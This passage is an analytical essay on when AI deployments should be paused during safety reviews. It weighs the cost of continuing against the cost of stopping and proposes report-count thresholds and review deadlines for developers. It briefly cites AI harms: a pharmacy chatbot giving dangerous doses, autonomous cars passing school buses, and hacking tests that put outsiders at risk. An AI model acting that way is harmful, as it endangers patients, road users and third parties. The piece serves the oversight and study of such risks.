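Whether to halt use during a review depends on how the harm from continuing compares with the harm from stopping. If the pharmacy's review takes a week and the true rate is three times the limit, the chatbot will give seven or eight more dangerous doses before the review ends. The pharmacy should turn off the chatbot's answers about doses for that week, since doing so would be only a minor inconvenience. Taking all of Waymo's cars off the road over the school bus passes would be much harder to justify, because switching passengers to human drivers would probably cause more injuries. Stopping OpenAI's hacking tests would have delayed some of the company's research, but continuing them put outsiders at risk without their consent, which is a strong reason to stop first and investigate afterwards.

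There are usually options between carrying on and stopping. Ratiu and colleagues suggest driving more slowly, keeping cars out of certain areas and, in an extreme case, grounding the fleet. Vaccine monitoring has a similar intermediate step. In *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea*, researchers tested monthly whether certain illnesses had become more common than usual after vaccination. When a result crossed the statistical threshold, they ran further analyses to check it.

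A review is less disruptive than a shutdown, so fewer reports should trigger it. The pharmacy might review its safety case after four reports in a month and turn off answers about doses after seven. If the true rate were exactly at the limit, it would carry out between one and two unnecessary reviews a year and turn off those answers unnecessarily about once in 18 years. At three times the limit, it would start a review in 85% of months. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) describes the same trade-off for AI models that continue to adapt while in use. An alarm should not take a working model offline prematurely, but it is useless if it responds too slowly when performance gets worse.

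A low threshold for review works only if reviews end. The Code requires a developer to file an initial report on a serious incident within two to 15 days of learning that its model was involved, depending on the kind of harm. But it gives the developer "a reasonable amount of time" to update its justification, and sets no rule on whether the model may stay in use meanwhile. A developer could keep a case under review for months while selling the model as before. A trigger rule should therefore set a deadline for the developer to either restore the argument or restrict the use that depended on it.
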